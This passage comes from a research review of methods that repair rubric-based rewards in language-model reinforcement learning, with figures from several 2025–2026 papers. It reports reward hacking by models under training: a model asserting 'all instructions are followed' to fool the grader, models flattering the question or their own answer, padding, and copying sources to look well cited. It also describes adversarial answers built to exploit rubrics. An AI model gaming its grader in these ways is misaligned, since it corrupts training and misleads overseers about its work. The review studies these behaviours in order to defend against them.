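The most direct addition is a criterion against a trick the developer has already seen. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. Early in the experiments, the model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the grader into giving undeserved credit. The team then added two criteria to every rubric, one requiring a clean answer without oddities such as long self-evaluations and the other requiring a complete last sentence.

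These criteria were unusually powerful because an answer earned a reward of 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise. If the grader noticed a boast, the answer earned 0. In a rubric with 20 equal criteria and an ordinary weighted score, the same boast would have lost the answer only 5% of the maximum score.

The team also trained the grader on experts' verdicts, which raised its F1 score against held-out human labels from 0.515 to 0.728. The repair therefore mostly targets grader errors, although the criterion about unfinished answers fills a gap in the rubric.

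With the all-or-nothing reward, the share of answers that met every criterion on the AdvancedIF benchmark rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. Rewarding the share of criteria met gave 53.6%. This comparison favours the all-or-nothing reward, because the benchmark scores answers in the same way. Experts wrote the benchmark's rubrics, but a model, o3-mini, judged the answers. The evidence for the two added criteria is weaker. He et al. say that the criteria "fully address" the problem, but they give examples rather than counts of how often the model boasted.

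Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, used a similar repair at Ant Group. They examined answers from early training runs that had suspiciously high rewards and sorted the recurring tricks into types. They then built a filter for two of these types: praising the user's question at the start, and praising the answer itself. An answer that triggers the filter gets a reward of 0, whatever its other merits.

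The filter targets grader errors. Huang and colleagues call it deterministic, but the published version is a set of instructions for a language model, so it can make mistakes too. They report that it prevented sudden jumps in reward and let them train for longer. The finished model scored 5.2 points higher than its base model on average across seven benchmarks of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction-following, but this gain comes from the whole training method, so the filter's share of it is unknown. The benchmarks are scored automatically, and the team says they did not consistently reflect the human ratings it also collected.

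Both repairs suit tricks that are easy to recognise and appear in only some of the answers in a group. Ryu and colleagues' general criteria against padding had little effect, possibly because nearly every answer failed them.

### Criteria written during training

A developer can also have a model write new criteria during training, so that nobody has to spot each trick by hand. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) starts with rubrics written by people. At each step, the current policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and an older version of the model writes eight more. For each of the eight pairs, o3-mini lists differences that the rubric does not cover and turns them into criteria. After removing duplicates, the program adds about eight new criteria to the prompt's rubric and then computes the rewards.

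In one of their examples, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers earn full marks, although one adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid and the other adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Comparing the answers side by side can reveal both differences.

To support the method, the team proves that if the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric lacks some of them, the error in the direction of training is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing ones. Adding the missing criteria lowers that limit. But the proof assumes that every criterion in the rubric belongs to the true reward, and o3-mini might write some that do not.

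The method mainly addresses gaps in rubrics, though a new criterion against self-praise could also help when a grader is easily misled. It improved on the original human-written rubrics by up to 8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers to the team's own test questions. Some other tests, such as GPQA-Diamond, have answer keys, so their results do not depend on a judge's preferences.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, used evolving rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. Before training, a language model uses search results to write a starting rubric for most questions. At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads all the answers to a question and the material the policy found, then writes two kinds of new criteria. Positive criteria reward useful knowledge that the rubric lacks, and negative criteria penalise bad habits,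 such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look precise.

To keep the list short, the program deletes any new criterion on which all the answers score the same and keeps those with the widest spread of scores. This reduces the amount of grading, since a criterion with no spread has no effect in GRPO. But if every answer copies its sources, they all score the same on the criterion against copying, so the program deletes that criterion when copying is most widespread.

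Yang and colleagues' experiments give another reason for caution about favouring criteria that some answers meet and others fail. POW3R, which gives these criteria more weight, had a medical score of 27.0 late in training, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training. Yang and colleagues suggest that these may be the criteria the policy is learning to exploit. However, the difference is small, and they used a simplified version of POW3R.

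Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's HealthBench score from 38.1 to 52.8 and its average over four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. OpenAI's Deep Research, a commercial system, averaged 64.9. The evolving rubrics, which target gaps in the rubrics, may account for only part of the gain, because the training also included separate rewards for format, searching and citations. People wrote or checked the benchmarks' rubrics, but models used them to score the answers.

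### Repairing a rubric before training

Updating a rubric during training means paying a model to write criteria at every step. Two other methods do this work once, in advance.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, begin by asking which errors in a reward matter most. In theory, training with a drift penalty of strength β leads to a policy that writes answer y with probability proportional to

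π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀ is the original policy and r is the reward. Suppose the original policy's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1. The trained policy then takes 63% of its answers from the tenth with the highest rewards and less than 1% from the bottom half. A reward that misjudges bad answers does little harm, while one that can't tell an excellent answer from a good one misdirects most of the training.

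The team therefore had GPT-4.1 refine each rubric by comparing strong answers. The program scores a pool of answers with the current rubric and picks the top two. GPT-4.1 then identifies what distinguishes them and adds it to the rubric, and the process repeats. Two answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring answers to say that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis.

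The table shows results for a model trained on medical questions. The win rate is against Qwen3-8B.

| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the question alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined with one pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined with one pair from a stronger model | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Refined with four pairs from the stronger model | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Refined with four pairs from several strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

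In longer runs, performance with the original rubrics peaked early and then dropped quickly. With the most refined rubrics, it also declined, but much later. This may be because the rubrics remained poor at telling good answers apart, which matters most according to the theory. When GPT-4.1 preferred one of two good answers, the original rubrics matched its preference 40.3% of the time and the most refined ones 47.9%, with ties counted as wrong.

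This method addresses rubric gaps, and only models judged the results. Zhang and colleagues deliberately used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to decide the win rates, so that a mismatch between the criteria used for each would not confuse the comparison. The win rates therefore measure success by GPT-4.1's standards. The HealthBench scores are more independent because physicians wrote those rubrics.

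*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for weaknesses in a rubric by attacking it. One model writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion despite a serious defect. The attack succeeds if the grader gives the answer full marks and a separate judge confirms the defect. For example, a rubric for "What is the capital of France?" might check only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that also says Paris is in Asia would pass.

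Another model then revises the rubric. The program accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. This continues for up to seven rounds.

The team tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was already known. Averaged over nine test sets, rubrics written directly from the question picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for those made with the *Chasing the Tail* method and 77.1% for the attacked and repaired rubrics. The repairs did more than lengthen the rubrics, since the average number of criteria on one group of tests rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

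The attacking model had to write out the bad answer for repair to help much. When it only described possible defects, accuracy was 71.7%, barely better than with no repair. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that models are poor at noticing what a list leaves out. Models are better at judging a concrete answer.

The researchers then trained three small models on general questions with each kind of rubric. Rubric Armor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. It narrowly lost the other two to *Chasing the Tail*, both on scores that do not correct for length or style. Yang, Zhang and colleagues treat this pattern as indirect evidence of less reward hacking, since padding would have helped on the uncorrected scores. They did not continue any run past its peak to see whether the decline came later.

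The method targets rubric gaps, but it may also reduce grader errors. If a bad answer passes because the grader reads a criterion too generously, the attack still counts as a success, and the revision can make the criterion's wording stricter.

### Letting a program make the comparison

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, address grader errors by giving the grader less to decide. Their models answer questions about images, such as what time a clock shows. For a criterion with a definite value, a language model only extracts the value that the answer states, and an ordinary program compares it with the correct one. The extracting model receives neither the correct value nor the image, because it might otherwise fill in the right time for an answer that never gave one. A language model still judges criteria that need interpretation, again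 without seeing the image.

The Huawei team tested the grader on 1,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 deliberately faulty ones. The table covers two of the four kinds of faulty answer.

| Grading method | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Wrongly passed, no final answer | Wrongly passed, written to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction and program | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| The same, without hiding the correct value | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
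| No program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

The method without the program is slightly more accurate on ordinary answers but easier to fool, so a developer who checked only ordinary answers would choose it.

The full method averaged between 77.7 and 78.2 over 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 for rewarding only the final answer. Yu and colleagues chose the best saved version of each model using the same benchmarks, so all these scores are somewhat inflated. Models supplied the labels for the grader test, and no people judged the answers.

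The reward also has a gate, which sets it to 0 if an answer fails any essential criterion. In the earlier sodium bicarbonate example, the answer with the dangerous dose of 780 mEq earned the higher reward. With this gated reward, a model would extract "780 mEq", a program would reject it, and the answer would earn 0. Nobody has tested this on medical text, and it would work only for facts that the rubric writer can express as a value, such as a dose or the side of the body. An answer with the right dose could still earn a high reward for thousands of characters of padding.
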